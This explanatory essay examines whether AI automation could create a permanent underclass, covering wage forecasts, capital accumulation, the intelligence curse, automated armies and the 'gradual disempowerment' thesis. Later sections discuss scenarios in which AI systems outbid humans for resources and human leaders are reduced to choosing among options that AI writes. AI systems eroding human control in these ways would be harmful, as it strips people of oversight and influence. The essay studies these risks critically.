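The alarmed camp expects something like Korinek and Suh's AGI or burst-of-automation scenarios. The patient camp expects something closer to business as usual, because unreliable systems and slow-moving organisations limit the speed of automation. The excited camp expects people to keep finding valuable new tasks. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, is confident they will. Autor and Brynjolfsson think they could, if employers and governments make the right choices.

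Autor and Korinek debated the question in February 2026. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Korinek argued that the enormous sums AI companies were investing made sense only if the companies expected to replace a great deal of labour. Autor replied that AI could create value across the economy without ending most work, and that new technologies had created whole industries before. Korinek answered that the historical link between technology and rising wages might not hold. Both have a point, but large investments show only what investors expect, which may turn out to be wrong.

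The *Wall Street Journal* interviewed them again in June, this time with Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab, according to MIT's *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* (2026). MIT News quotes Autor as doubting that "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how" would lose their economic value. Gimbel is more concerned with the transition than the final state, and says in the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* that the pressing question is how painful the shock will be.

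Acemoglu is harder to classify. Tawil puts him in the patient camp because he has argued that neither theory nor data supports forecasts of a rapid productivity boom. By October 2026 he was calling AI potentially very important and transformative, in posts that Joshua Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. But he also argued that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence, and that democratic institutions should decide the technology's direction.

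Economists who expect AI to progress slowly may still expect job losses. The *Wall Street Journal* also asked 16 economists for forecasts. Chandar reports in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that all of them expected AI to raise productivity. Five predicted a net loss of jobs, eight predicted no change and two predicted growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo were among the five.

### When could machines do everything?

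Forecasts range from a few years to more than a century, partly because people are predicting different things.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Vinod Khosla, technology investor (2025) | AI replaces 80% of jobs by 2030 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher (2023) | AGI arrives in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043 |
| Matthew Barnett, start-up co-founder | A 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and 2 in 3 within 100 |
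| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues (published 2025) | Full automation of labour soon after 2100 (median) |

Khosla's date seems too early, because it leaves very little time to build robots and reorganise workplaces. Technology executives and investors also have a financial interest in sounding confident about AI. The researchers' median may be too late, because they answered the survey in 2023 and AI has improved a great deal since.

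As Restrepo defines it, AGI makes it possible to automate all work, but firms may not have enough computing power to do so, or may find people cheaper. This helps explain the spread in forecasts, because Hinton's could be right even if full automation took decades longer.

Pay could start falling well before either date. In Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, it collapses after about three years, while people are still needed for some tasks.

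## Would the gap between owners and non-owners become permanent?

If wages disappeared and nobody redistributed anything, people without capital would have almost no way of getting any, so the gap between them and the owners would probably last. It is much less certain that the same families would stay rich, because heirs spend money, investments fail and returns may fall. A lasting gap also need not mean poverty, and several writers who predict one expect people without capital to live comfortably.

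### How people without wealth get some

Most people who start without capital get it by saving part of their pay. Suppose one family has $1 million and another has $100,000. Each saves $10,000 of its wages a year for 40 years, earns 5 percent a year after inflation on its capital and reinvests everything. The table compares this with a world where both have enough to live on but no wages to save.

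| | Richer family | Poorer family | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1 million | $100,000 | 10 to 1 |
| After 40 years of saving from wages | $8.2 million | $1.9 million | 4.3 to 1 |
| After 40 years without wages | $7.0 million | $0.7 million | 10 to 1 |

A third family that started with nothing would have $1.2 million after 40 years of saving from wages. Without wages, it would still have nothing, unless it received a public payment large enough to save from.

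Some people rise much faster, for example by starting a company. Rudolf Laine (2024) argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that this is possible because talent is surprisingly hard to buy. It is scarce and hard for investors to recognise, and the most talented people often care more about their project than about pay. His examples include the Wright brothers, who had the resources of a bicycle shop but beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to fly, and SpaceX, which overtook Jeff Bezos's older rocket company, Blue Origin. A reader objected that SpaceX was never the poorer of the two.

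AI that could do all work would remove these obstacles. Once one AI system was an outstanding engineer, anyone who could pay for the computing power could run a thousand copies. A venture capital fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without finding founders. Laine thinks politics might stay the most open route, since voters probably want human politicians, but fears that society as a whole could become "permanently static".

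For now, AI may be making it easier for non-owners to become owners. Laine agrees that it has made starting a company easier, and swyx argues in *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent* that AI increases class mobility even as it widens the gaps between classes. A reader commenting on Laine's essay on the forum LessWrong pointed out that Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic despite having more money, data and computing power. So talent can still beat capital, but those two companies got ahead largely through the people they hired, and full automation would end that advantage.

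Some people already have both high pay and a lot of capital, a group that the economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman describe in *The End of Upward Mobility* (2026). About 3 percent of Americans are in the top tenth for income from work, income from capital and total income, compared with less than 1 percent of people in Mexico. The American group has grown since the early 1980s, while mobility between generations has fallen.

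Americans in this group receive an average of about $20,500 per person from capital, or more than $80,000 for a family of four. They can fall back on their salaries if share prices fall and on their investments if they lose their jobs. About 60 percent of American households have negligible income from capital, according to Milanović and Gilman, so they lack this protection. A surgeon and a cleaner could both lose their wages to automation in the same year, but the surgeon would have had decades of high pay with which to buy shares.

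Before AI, the share of American children who earn more than their parents had already fallen from about 90 percent for those born in 1940 to about 50 percent for those born in the 1980s, according to research by Raj Chetty and colleagues cited in The Straits Times' *Income growth alone won’t sustain social mobility in Singapore* (2026). But *Class Mobility in the Era of Rising Inequality* (Wodtke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that overall movement between classes stayed about the same for Americans born between 1945 and 1990. Mobility declined among people from the upper and lower classes and rose among those from the middle.

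The two studies measure different things. If every family's income doubled, all children would earn more than their parents, but no family's rank would change. An automated economy with generous public payments could look like that. According to the University of Chicago's *Has class mobility in America really changed?*, fewer people now move up through the creation of better jobs and more move by outcompeting others for existing ones, but both kinds of movement depend on there being jobs.

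### Piketty's argument, with robots

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated with each generation until a war or some other shock interrupts the process. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future. They argue roughly as follows:

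1. Rich people save more of their income than others and earn higher returns on their investments. Piketty found, for example, that the larger an American university's endowment was, the higher the return it earned between 1980 and 2010.
2. In the past, this process has limited itself. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as owners accumulate capital, each additional piece earns less and wages rise.
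3. Piketty believed that capital could replace workers easily enough to avoid this limit. Most of the evidence is against him, including a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies.
4. Robots that need no workers stay useful however many of them there are. The capital share then rises towards 100 percent, and accumulation no longer raises wages enough to correct the imbalance.
5. Income becomes about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares.
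6. If the rich go on saving more and earning higher returns, inequality keeps growing.

Trammell and Patel think inequality would stop rising at a very high level, such as a Gini coefficient of 0.95, if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same share of their income, earned the same return and avoided disasters. The highest Gini coefficient recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The first five steps are enough to make inequality extreme, but only the last makes it grow without limit.

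In his reply, *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the essay's conclusion follows from its assumptions but finds those assumptions absurd. He doubts that people would still own and control the capital in a world full of machines more capable than they are.

### What saving does when there are no wages

If a family has no income except from capital, its wealth grows by whatever part of that income it doesn't spend:

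growth rate of wealth = saving rate × return

At a 10 percent return, a family that saves 80 percent of its income becomes 8 percent richer each year, while one that saves 50 percent becomes 5 percent richer. The table shows what each would have after 50 years if both started with $1 million.

| Return | Family saving 80% | Family saving 50% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.2 million | $1.6 million | 1.3 |
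| 5% | $7.1 million | $3.4 million | 2.1 |
| 10% | $46.9 million | $11.5 million | 4.1 |
| 30% | $47 billion | $1.1 billion | 43 |

If the two families saved the same share and earned the same return, neither would pull ahead. Differences in returns have a similar effect to differences in saving. If both saved 80 percent but one earned 10 percent and the other 8 percent, the first would be about twice as rich after 50 years.

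Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning higher returns because they can invest in companies that the public can't. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. A company whose value lies in secret technology is hard for outsiders to judge, so it may prefer to raise money from a few large investors who can afford to investigate it. If a few people owned nearly all wealth, companies would also have little reason to list their shares publicly. AI might reverse this trend by making companies easier to value and small savings easier to pool, but Trammell and Patel think the gap in returns is unlikely to disappear.

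### Heirs who spend or divide a fortune

Large families can break up a fortune quickly. At 8 percent a year, wealth grows tenfold in 30 years. If the thrifty family has three children, each inherits a little over three times what the parents started with. The family that saves only half its income grows its wealth 4.3-fold in the same period, so if it has one child, that child inherits more than each of the thrifty family's heirs.

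Heirs also waste money, which Trammell and Patel consider an important limit on how long fortunes have lasted. In an automated economy, a family that spent its capital could not earn it back by working. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich people to limit what their descendants can spend, for instance with trusts that pay out slowly, and suggest that AI could make these limits easier to enforce. Mowshowitz doubts that there would be many inheritances, because he expects such advanced technology to cure ageing.

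A spendthrift heir would do little for people without capital. If she bought a $50 million yacht from an automated shipyard, the money would go to the shipyard's owners and suppliers. Today, some of the money would pay welders and carpenters, who could save part of their wages. Without those jobs, her fortune would mostly pass to other owners, unless she gave it away.

### When capital becomes abundant

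The return on capital could fall as machines multiply, even if the machines needed no workers. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that people would stop adding to their capital once the return no longer made saving worthwhile. He suggests they need 3 to 5 percent a year for putting off spending, plus enough to replace the value their machines lose. Advanced AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because better models come out. A $100 machine would then have to earn at least $33 a year.

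For the labour share to fall to zero in this way, new machines would have to keep earning that much for ever, however many already existed. If returns fell below that level, accumulation would stop. Owners might then receive 70 or 80 percent of national income, and workers the rest. In a much richer economy, the workers' share could be large enough for them to save some of it, so people without capital could still acquire some.

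Mowshowitz replies that asking how easily capital can replace labour makes no sense in a world where it has already done so completely. That answers only part of the objection, because machines could still run short of land or energy. Albrecht's 30 percent depreciation figure also applies to cutting-edge AI hardware, while buildings and power lines last for decades. Chips lose value quickly because new ones do more for the same money, which makes investing in new chips more attractive.

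Albrecht makes a good case that inequality might not grow without limit, but a gap can last without growing. At a 2 percent return, the thrifty family in the table still gets ahead of the other, but slowly. Someone with no capital and no wage doesn't catch up at any rate of return.

### Owners who lose everything

Bad investments ruin rich people today and could still do so in an automated economy. Suppose an investment is equally likely to double or halve each year. It gains 25 percent a year on average, but an investor who puts in all her money is back where she started after one good year and one bad one. If she instead puts in half her money each year and keeps the rest in cash, she is up 12.5 percent after the same two years.

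The Kelly rule is a formula for how much of one's wealth to risk to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. In this example, the amount is half. Trammell and Patel say that if everyone had the same opportunities and saved at the same rate, people who invested roughly this way would almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. More cautious investors would fall behind, and bolder ones would go broke. AI advisers would make it easy to follow such a rule, and individual genius at investing would no longer matter much.

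Owners could find it harder to keep their wealth during the transition. In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, Milanović expects AI to destroy the value of much existing capital and impoverish the people who own the "wrong" kind. The owner of an office block might end up no better off than the accountants who used to work there. The LessWrong discussion of Laine's essay includes a similar point from history, that Roman emperors, medieval lords and Gilded Age industrialists all thought their power was permanent.

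This is a good reason to doubt that today's richest families will own most of the world's wealth in a century. But many of the merchants and inventors who overtook old elites rose through their own work. In a fully automated economy, the people overtaking the richest would mostly be other owners.

### Homes, pensions and small shareholdings

Most American families own something, but Trammell and Patel argue that these families own the wrong things to be on the owners' side of the divide. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house in Kansas City can't be used to build robots or run data centres. Its land is unlikely to be worth much either, since the price of the median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

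Suppose one family has $400,000 in a house and another has $400,000 in shares. If shares rise tenfold and house prices stay the same, the second family becomes ten times as rich as the first. But the first family doesn't have to pay rent, which could matter more than its relative wealth if demand for land and energy pushed up the cost of living, as some models of full automation predict.

Retirement accounts invested in shares would grow too, but traditional pensions would not, and about two-fifths of families own no shares. For families that do, even a small holding might be enough to keep them out of an underclass. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who worry about joining one. He jokes that the worst they can expect is a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, since Amodei has pledged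 to give away a tenth of his wealth.

Alexander made the argument more soberly in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grew a hundredfold, someone with $25,000 in shares today would have $2.5 million. People with no savings would need help, but giving them today's standard of living would take only about 1 percent of total wealth. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government.

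The arithmetic is right, but the growth would take decades. An economy growing by 10 percent a year needs 48 years to become a hundred times as large, and one growing by 18 percent needs 28. Someone who lost her job at the start and spent $40,000 a year would use up $25,000 in savings in less than eight months. Alexander acknowledges that people in the first industries affected could have a very bad time, possibly for longer than their savings last.

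Alexander's calculation also assumes that the shares ordinary people can buy grow as fast as the economy. They might not if private companies captured much of the growth. The 1 percent would also help only if someone gave it away. A reader on LessWrong doubted that the future rich would be as generous to distant strangers as Alexander expects, because that generosity depends on a culture that AI could change.

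### Poor, or comfortable and stuck?

People who warn of a permanent underclass disagree about how its members would live. The Substack essay *Will You Escape the Permanent Underclass?* gives one of the bleakest accounts. It predicts that perhaps 60 to 70 percent of people would depend on support from a tax base that shrinks as owners move their capital to low-tax countries. Those who still had jobs would clean houses or care for the elderly at subsistence wages. But the essay also says goods might become so cheap that even a modest basic income would pay for a good life.

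| Account | How people without capital live | Their chance of catching up |
|---|---|---|
| *Will You Escape the Permanent Underclass?* | On subsistence wages or meagre benefits | None, because they can't save |
| Milanović | On a minimum benefit for life, or low to moderate wages in services | Small, and service workers may lose their jobs too |
| Laine | Probably in comfort, thanks to public payments or charity | Very small, with politics perhaps the best route |
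| Trammell and Patel | Possibly well, since absolute wages could even be very high | Almost none without redistribution |

People would face hardship only if wages fell below the cost of necessities and governments and donors didn't give them enough help. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes the first condition, in which people with little savings can't support themselves after the transition. A country that automated all its work could have no poverty if it gave people enough help, while one that automated only half could have severe poverty if it cut benefits.

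People could be stuck in their economic position even if they live well. Laine's best case is something like a much richer Norway, with AI in place of oil, where everyone lives well but children grow up with "social mobility extinct". A scenario called AI 2040 ends similarly, with some people buying up other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that the scenario treats an underclass that is "rich by 2026 standards" as acceptable in an otherwise wonderful future. It points out that the wealthy end up in control only because people are allowed to sell their claims.

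Mowshowitz would gladly accept a future in which other people owned galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and his family didn't age or die. He also cites a review in *Nature*, which found that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. That evidence is useful, but it comes from societies where people can still hope to improve their position through work.

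Many people seem to care about their relative position. Monroe (2026), in *The U.S. public is angry about economic conditions*, suggests that middle-class Americans may feel they are falling behind because the gap between them and the top is growing. Relative wealth can also have material effects. If a family's income doubles while rich people's income rises tenfold, the family can buy more clothes and medicine, but it will probably be outbid for a house by the sea. Extreme wealth can also buy political influence, which might leave people who were comfortable worse off.

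Whole countries could be stuck in the same way. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import machines and give underused workers more productive work. Trammell and Patel expect this catching up to slow or stop when machines no longer need workers. A country with a twentieth as much capital per person as the United States would then have roughly a twentieth of the US income per person, and cheap labour would no longer help it catch up.

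In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht thinks a permanent gap between countries with leading AI companies and countries without them is a greater danger than an American underclass, since Americans can vote for a government that can tax those companies. He expects countries without such companies to do well by today's standards but to lose most of their influence over the rest of the world.

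### Should people buy shares while they can?

The usual advice for avoiding the underclass is to build up capital before wages fall. *Will You Escape the Permanent Underclass?* estimates that people have one to three decades to do this. *Against the permanent underclass*, another LessWrong post, describes acquaintances who feel they must "get the bag" while they still can, and raises the concern that this fear gives people an excuse to build powerful AI as fast as possible.

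Shares can provide some insurance against losing a job to AI. Take an accountant who earns $80,000 a year and has $100,000 in a fund that tracks the whole stock market. If AI replaces her and the fund triples, her shares are worth almost four years' pay. If AI disappoints and the fund falls by half, she loses $50,000 but probably keeps her job. The insurance fails if she loses her job during a crash, so she also needs some cash.

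She doesn't need to bet everything on AI companies, because a fund of American shares already contains a lot of them. Alexander points out that employees of AI companies differ from other people mainly in owning their employers' shares, and anyone can buy shares in Google. He advises against putting 75 percent of one's money there. Current prices already include investors' hopes for AI, so buyers could earn a poor return even if the technology succeeds. Trammell and Patel add that share prices might fall while dividends rise.

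Buying shares is much less likely to improve someone's rank. The average household in the top 0.1 percent has about $204 million, roughly 8,000 times as much as someone with $25,000. If both fortunes grow at the same rate, the ratio stays the same. Trammell and Patel tell readers who want a noticeable share of future wealth to start early, get into private AI companies and take unusually large risks. They also warn these readers that "you will probably go bust", so this would be terrible advice for someone who mainly wants to avoid hardship.

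About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so they can't follow even the cautious version. Those who can are relying on the law to keep protecting what they buy. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, imagines a government taking over the AI companies, leaving the machines running and the former shareholders with nothing.

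## Would people whose work is not needed lose their bargaining power?

People whose work nobody needed would lose most of their power over employers, and governments would have less reason to look after them. They could still vote, and a majority can vote to tax the owners of the machines. Evidence from oil-rich countries suggests that dictatorships last longer when the government has its own source of money, but established democracies can find oil and stay democratic. No government has yet been able to also do without people as workers, soldiers and officials, so the effect of that is unknown.

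### What people bargain with

If dockworkers strike at a port that earns $10 million a day, its owners lose that much every day until they settle. If automatic cranes can do the work, the strike costs the owners nothing, so the dockworkers can no longer pressure them by refusing to work, even if they are as skilled and angry as before.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who stays in power, by voting or revolting. A government that wants more tax revenue has reason to build schools and run honest courts, because educated people whose property is safe earn more. Silicon Valley companies offered free meals and did their employees' laundry because programmers were hard to replace.

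Drago and Laine also borrow a military example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a study of how technology shapes states. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and economic inequality fell once mass armies replaced the elite.

Automation could weaken the tax link even while making governments richer. Suppose again that automation doubles a country's income from 100 to 200 but cuts wages from 60 to 10, and that the government taxes all income at 25 percent. Before automation, it collects 15 from workers and 10 from owners. Afterwards, it collects 2.5 from workers and 47.5 from owners. The government has twice as much money to spend on its citizens, but it loses very little revenue if they are ill, badly educated or on strike.

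### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine compare this future with rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from a resource such as oil. These governments can neglect schools and courts without losing much revenue. In the AI version, which Drago and Laine call the "intelligence curse", governments would rely on taxes from AI companies, companies would earn their profits from machines, and neither would get a return on investing in people.

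Drago and Laine also use this argument to answer people who think some jobs will always be safe. Parents may still want a human teacher, but a government that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies brought in 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil brings in about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

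They expect the AI version to be worse. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them because oil runs out, whereas AI doesn't. Oil states also need people to run ministries and guard palaces, which AI might eventually do.

Their own examples show that neglect isn't inevitable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both were very poor autocracies in the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who compared the two countries, argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt and otherwise keep the money.

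Citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman have little say over their governments, but many of them live well. A permanent underclass could be in the same situation. Some writers on AI overlook such cases. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, wrongly lists both countries among states where most citizens live in "abject poverty".

### Does oil keep countries undemocratic?

In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner summarise two decades of research linking oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil war and slow growth. Much of this research compares countries, which can mislead because countries differ in more than their oil. Saudi Arabia is a monarchy with oil and Portugal is a democracy without it, but they also differ in history, religion and neighbours, any of which might explain why only Portugal is a democracy.

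Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, avoided this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, using data that go back as far as 1800. If oil blocks democracy, a country should become less democratic, or at least stay undemocratic, as its oil income grows. They found no such pattern, and many of their calculations suggested that resources help democracy. After examining 53 resource-reliant countries one by one, they concluded that at most eight might have suffered a resource curse.

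Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion. For most of those two centuries, countries produced almost no oil. No country produced $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing at least $500 worth per person as oil producers, the difference was fivefold.

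They also object to the country-by-country results. Most of the 53 countries became more democratic, but the rest of the world's democracy scores rose more. If scores rise by 5 points in oil countries and by 30 points elsewhere, someone who looks only at the oil countries will conclude that oil does no harm.

Andersen and Ross make the stronger case for recent decades. Their explanation for the change around 1980 is also useful for thinking about AI. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts, and rulers began to receive the money, which they could use to cut taxes and reward supporters. The harm to democracy therefore appeared when governments gained control of the money, decades after the first big discoveries.

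Private companies receive most of the profits from AI today, as they did from oil before the 1970s. A dictator who seized the AI companies, or taxed them heavily, would be in the position of the ruler of an oil state after the 1970s. The same tax could support people who had lost their wages and help prevent a permanent underclass. Those people may need the government to collect this money, but a government that has it depends less on them.

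### Why Norway stayed democratic

Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and the country is still one of the world's most democratic. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that when Norway discovered oil it already had a stable democracy, an honest bureaucracy, working courts and a critical press.

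Other countries fit the same pattern. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Andersen and Ross's results are about dictatorships that fail to become democracies, so they don't show that oil destroys democracies. These findings are reassuring for the United States and Europe, but much less so for China or the Gulf.

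Some of the harm in oil states may also have little to do with bargaining power. In *Natural Resources*, van der Ploeg (2011) asks why Norway and Botswana did well when other resource-rich countries did badly. One possible explanation is "Dutch disease", in which oil exports push up the value of the currency and make a country's other exports too expensive to sell. A country could suffer from this even if its rulers cared about the population.

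Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large income that doesn't depend on most people's work. But its example doesn't settle whether a democracy could do so under full automation, when it would need nobody's work, because about 70 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff its ministries, hospitals and army.

### Revolts and automated armies

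Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote to prevent revolution. Offering money instead would not have worked, they argue, because nobody would have believed the payments would continue. People can threaten a government during a year of war or hunger, but once the unrest ends, the elite can stop paying. The vote lets people insist on payment even when there is no unrest.

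In a later book, Acemoglu and Robinson add that elites may have to share power when repression costs too much. The table uses invented numbers to show how automation could change their decision.

| What the elite can do | Cost with human police and soldiers | Cost with automated forces |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the vote and pay the taxes that voters choose | 20 | 20 |
| Put down revolts by force | 50 | 5 |
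| Lose a revolution | 100 | 100 |

An elite that relies on human forces loses least by extending the vote. Once those forces are automated, it would lose less by using repression, so it has no reason to give way.

Using police and soldiers against a crowd is risky for a government partly because they may refuse. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the police and soldiers waiting for them did not shoot. Machines would not refuse out of concern for relatives in the crowd. Surveillance could also let a government find the organisers before anyone marched. For these reasons, Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt, which may have helped the people of Oman, would help anyone under a dictatorship with advanced AI. They add that a ruler who buys people off can always go back to repressing them.

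Where people already have the vote, the elite would have to take it away. Automation could make that more tempting, because voters without wages would probably want much higher taxes on owners. But the table treats the rich and the commanders of the army as one group, which was more accurate in 1830 than it is now. In a democracy the elected government commands the army, so the owners of AI companies would have to win over or overthrow that government before they could use its machines. The greater danger may be a president who refuses to leave office and no longer needs officers to agree.

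A legislature could also require military machines to be programmed not to fire on unarmed crowds, and they might follow that rule more reliably than frightened conscripts would. That would help only if the president couldn't change the machines' instructions.

Fear of revolution doesn't explain every extension of the vote. Women won the vote in many countries where few politicians can have expected them to overthrow the state. Competition between parties and ideas about fairness must have mattered too, and neither depends on the threat of revolt.

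### Gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine worry mostly about what powerful people would do to everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that all humans, including the powerful, could lose influence without anyone planning it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other is automatic, because economies, cultures and governments can't run without people and tend to break down if they treat people too badly. The researchers think the automatic kind may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

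| | How people influence it now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | They do the work and decide what to buy | Machines do the work, make more of the purchasing decisions and sell mostly to other machines |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, and ideas that ruin a community tend to die out with it | AI systems create and spread ideas, including ones that harm people |
| State | People pay taxes, staff offices and courts, and serve in the police and army | Taxes come from AI profits, and machines administer, judge and police |

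Each step could look sensible. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to a faster rival. A ministry that uses AI to draft laws gets better drafts, and after a while its staff can't follow the reasoning without asking the AI. A lonely man finds an AI companion more patient than his friends. Elections continue, but the people who win them rely on AI systems to work out what is possible and to carry it out.

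In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich by today's standards but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the harsher one, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs, and the researchers consider human extinction possible.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another only moves the problem. If the economy stopped paying people and voters made the government do it, for example, people who used to support the government with their taxes would depend on it for their income. The government would then have economic power over them, instead of the other way round. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

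Their historical example is the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to shape both government policy and attitudes to smoking. But political influence over the industry eventually grew too. Governments taxed cigarettes heavily, banned most advertising for them and stopped people from smoking in restaurants, although the industry was still rich.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose control. A gradual process leaves time for scandals, strikes, elections and new laws, any of which could slow it. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that people's influence would shrink, but are less convincing on why it would shrink to nothing, since that requires voters and governments to keep failing to respond for many years. They do say, though,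 that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

### Votes without work

Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, objects that the idea of a permanent underclass treats capital as the only source of power and ignores law, votes and institutions. This is a strong objection. A share in an AI company is a legal claim that has value only because courts enforce it. Legislatures decide how much tax its owner pays and whether the company can build a data centre. An American billionaire has only one vote, and if automation impoverished most of the population, those people would be the largest voting bloc in the country's history.

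Leicht's argument also relies on Americans' power to vote for taxes on AI companies. He adds that their government could take over the companies, ban some kinds of automation or stop AI development. He expects companies and moderate politicians to offer concessions to prevent that. On this view, ordinary people can bargain through their votes and don't need to threaten a strike.

Pensioners are the best evidence for Krier's side. About four in five Americans over 65 neither work nor look for work, yet Social Security, the public pension, takes up about a fifth of federal spending, and politicians of both parties promise not to cut it. Retired people have this power mainly because so many of them vote, not because the economy needs their work.

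One reply is that pensioners worked for decades, and many people feel that they earned their pensions. Another is that younger workers expect to grow old, so they have a selfish reason to protect the system, and most have parents who would otherwise need their help. A third is that the officials who send out the payments and the soldiers who would have to enforce a cancelled election have pensions of their own to think about. Pensioners show that a group can be powerful without working in a country where other people work, but not what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

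Some of these replies are weaker than they look. Like a pensioner, an accountant who lost her job to AI at 45 would have worked for decades, and she would surely feel that the country owed her something. If nearly everyone were in her position, nearly everyone would have a selfish reason to protect public payments. The underclass would then also be most of the population, whereas pensioners are a minority.

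The most serious reply is that votes count only if someone carries out the result. Drago and Laine accept that voting gives people power, and think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. But they fear it won't last once governments have material reasons to get rid of it. Krier knows the danger too, having co-written the paper from which Drago and Laine take their picture of an all-seeing "despotic Leviathan".

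Krier seems right about the near future. In a working democracy, people who lose their jobs keep their votes, and governments that ignore them can lose office. In the longer term, their bargaining power depends largely on who gives orders to the machines that replace officials and soldiers, and on whether courts and legislatures can check those orders.

### Would the owners be safe?

Borretti agrees with Krier that the state is stronger than capital, but draws a much darker conclusion. The June 2026 essay argues that in a fully automated economy the rich would be as unnecessary as everyone else, and would lose their power soon afterwards. The argument goes like this:

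1. AI does the work of chief executives as well as everyone else's, so the owners contribute nothing except their legal title.
2. Governments respect property today mainly because people work and invest less if they expect the state to take what they make. An obedient AI works just as hard whoever owns it, so seizing an AI company costs the government nothing in lost output.
3. Sooner or later a war or another emergency gives the government a reason to do so. The owners have no army, and the dispossessed majority has no wish to defend them.
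4. The government's human leaders are next. They need sleep and they think slowly, so countries that leave military decisions to AI defeat countries that don't. The remaining leaders end up choosing from lists of options that AI systems have written for them.

History supports the first half of this. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an earlier essay with a similar thesis, notes that industrialists started with much less capital than landowners but quickly overtook them, because factories earned more than land and could expand faster. *Against the permanent underclass* asks how a ruling class of owners could keep its position, since it would need someone to protect its property and keep the computers running.

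But governments don't always confiscate property in emergencies. In the Second World War, the American government directed much of the country's industry and still paid the owners. Borretti would presumably answer that it needed their managers and engineers. But courts and constitutions also protected the owners, and that protection might last out of habit long after the economic reason for it had gone. Rich people can also move assets abroad and give money to politicians. Borretti admits that the argument depends on the claim that rich people have little political power, and that one essay probably won't convince doubters.

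The final step is the most speculative. Governments have kept people in charge of launching nuclear weapons, although a machine could react faster, because a mistaken launch would be catastrophic. They might treat other military decisions the same way. But whoever delegates the most to AI in business and war might gain an advantage every day, which isn't the case with nuclear weapons.

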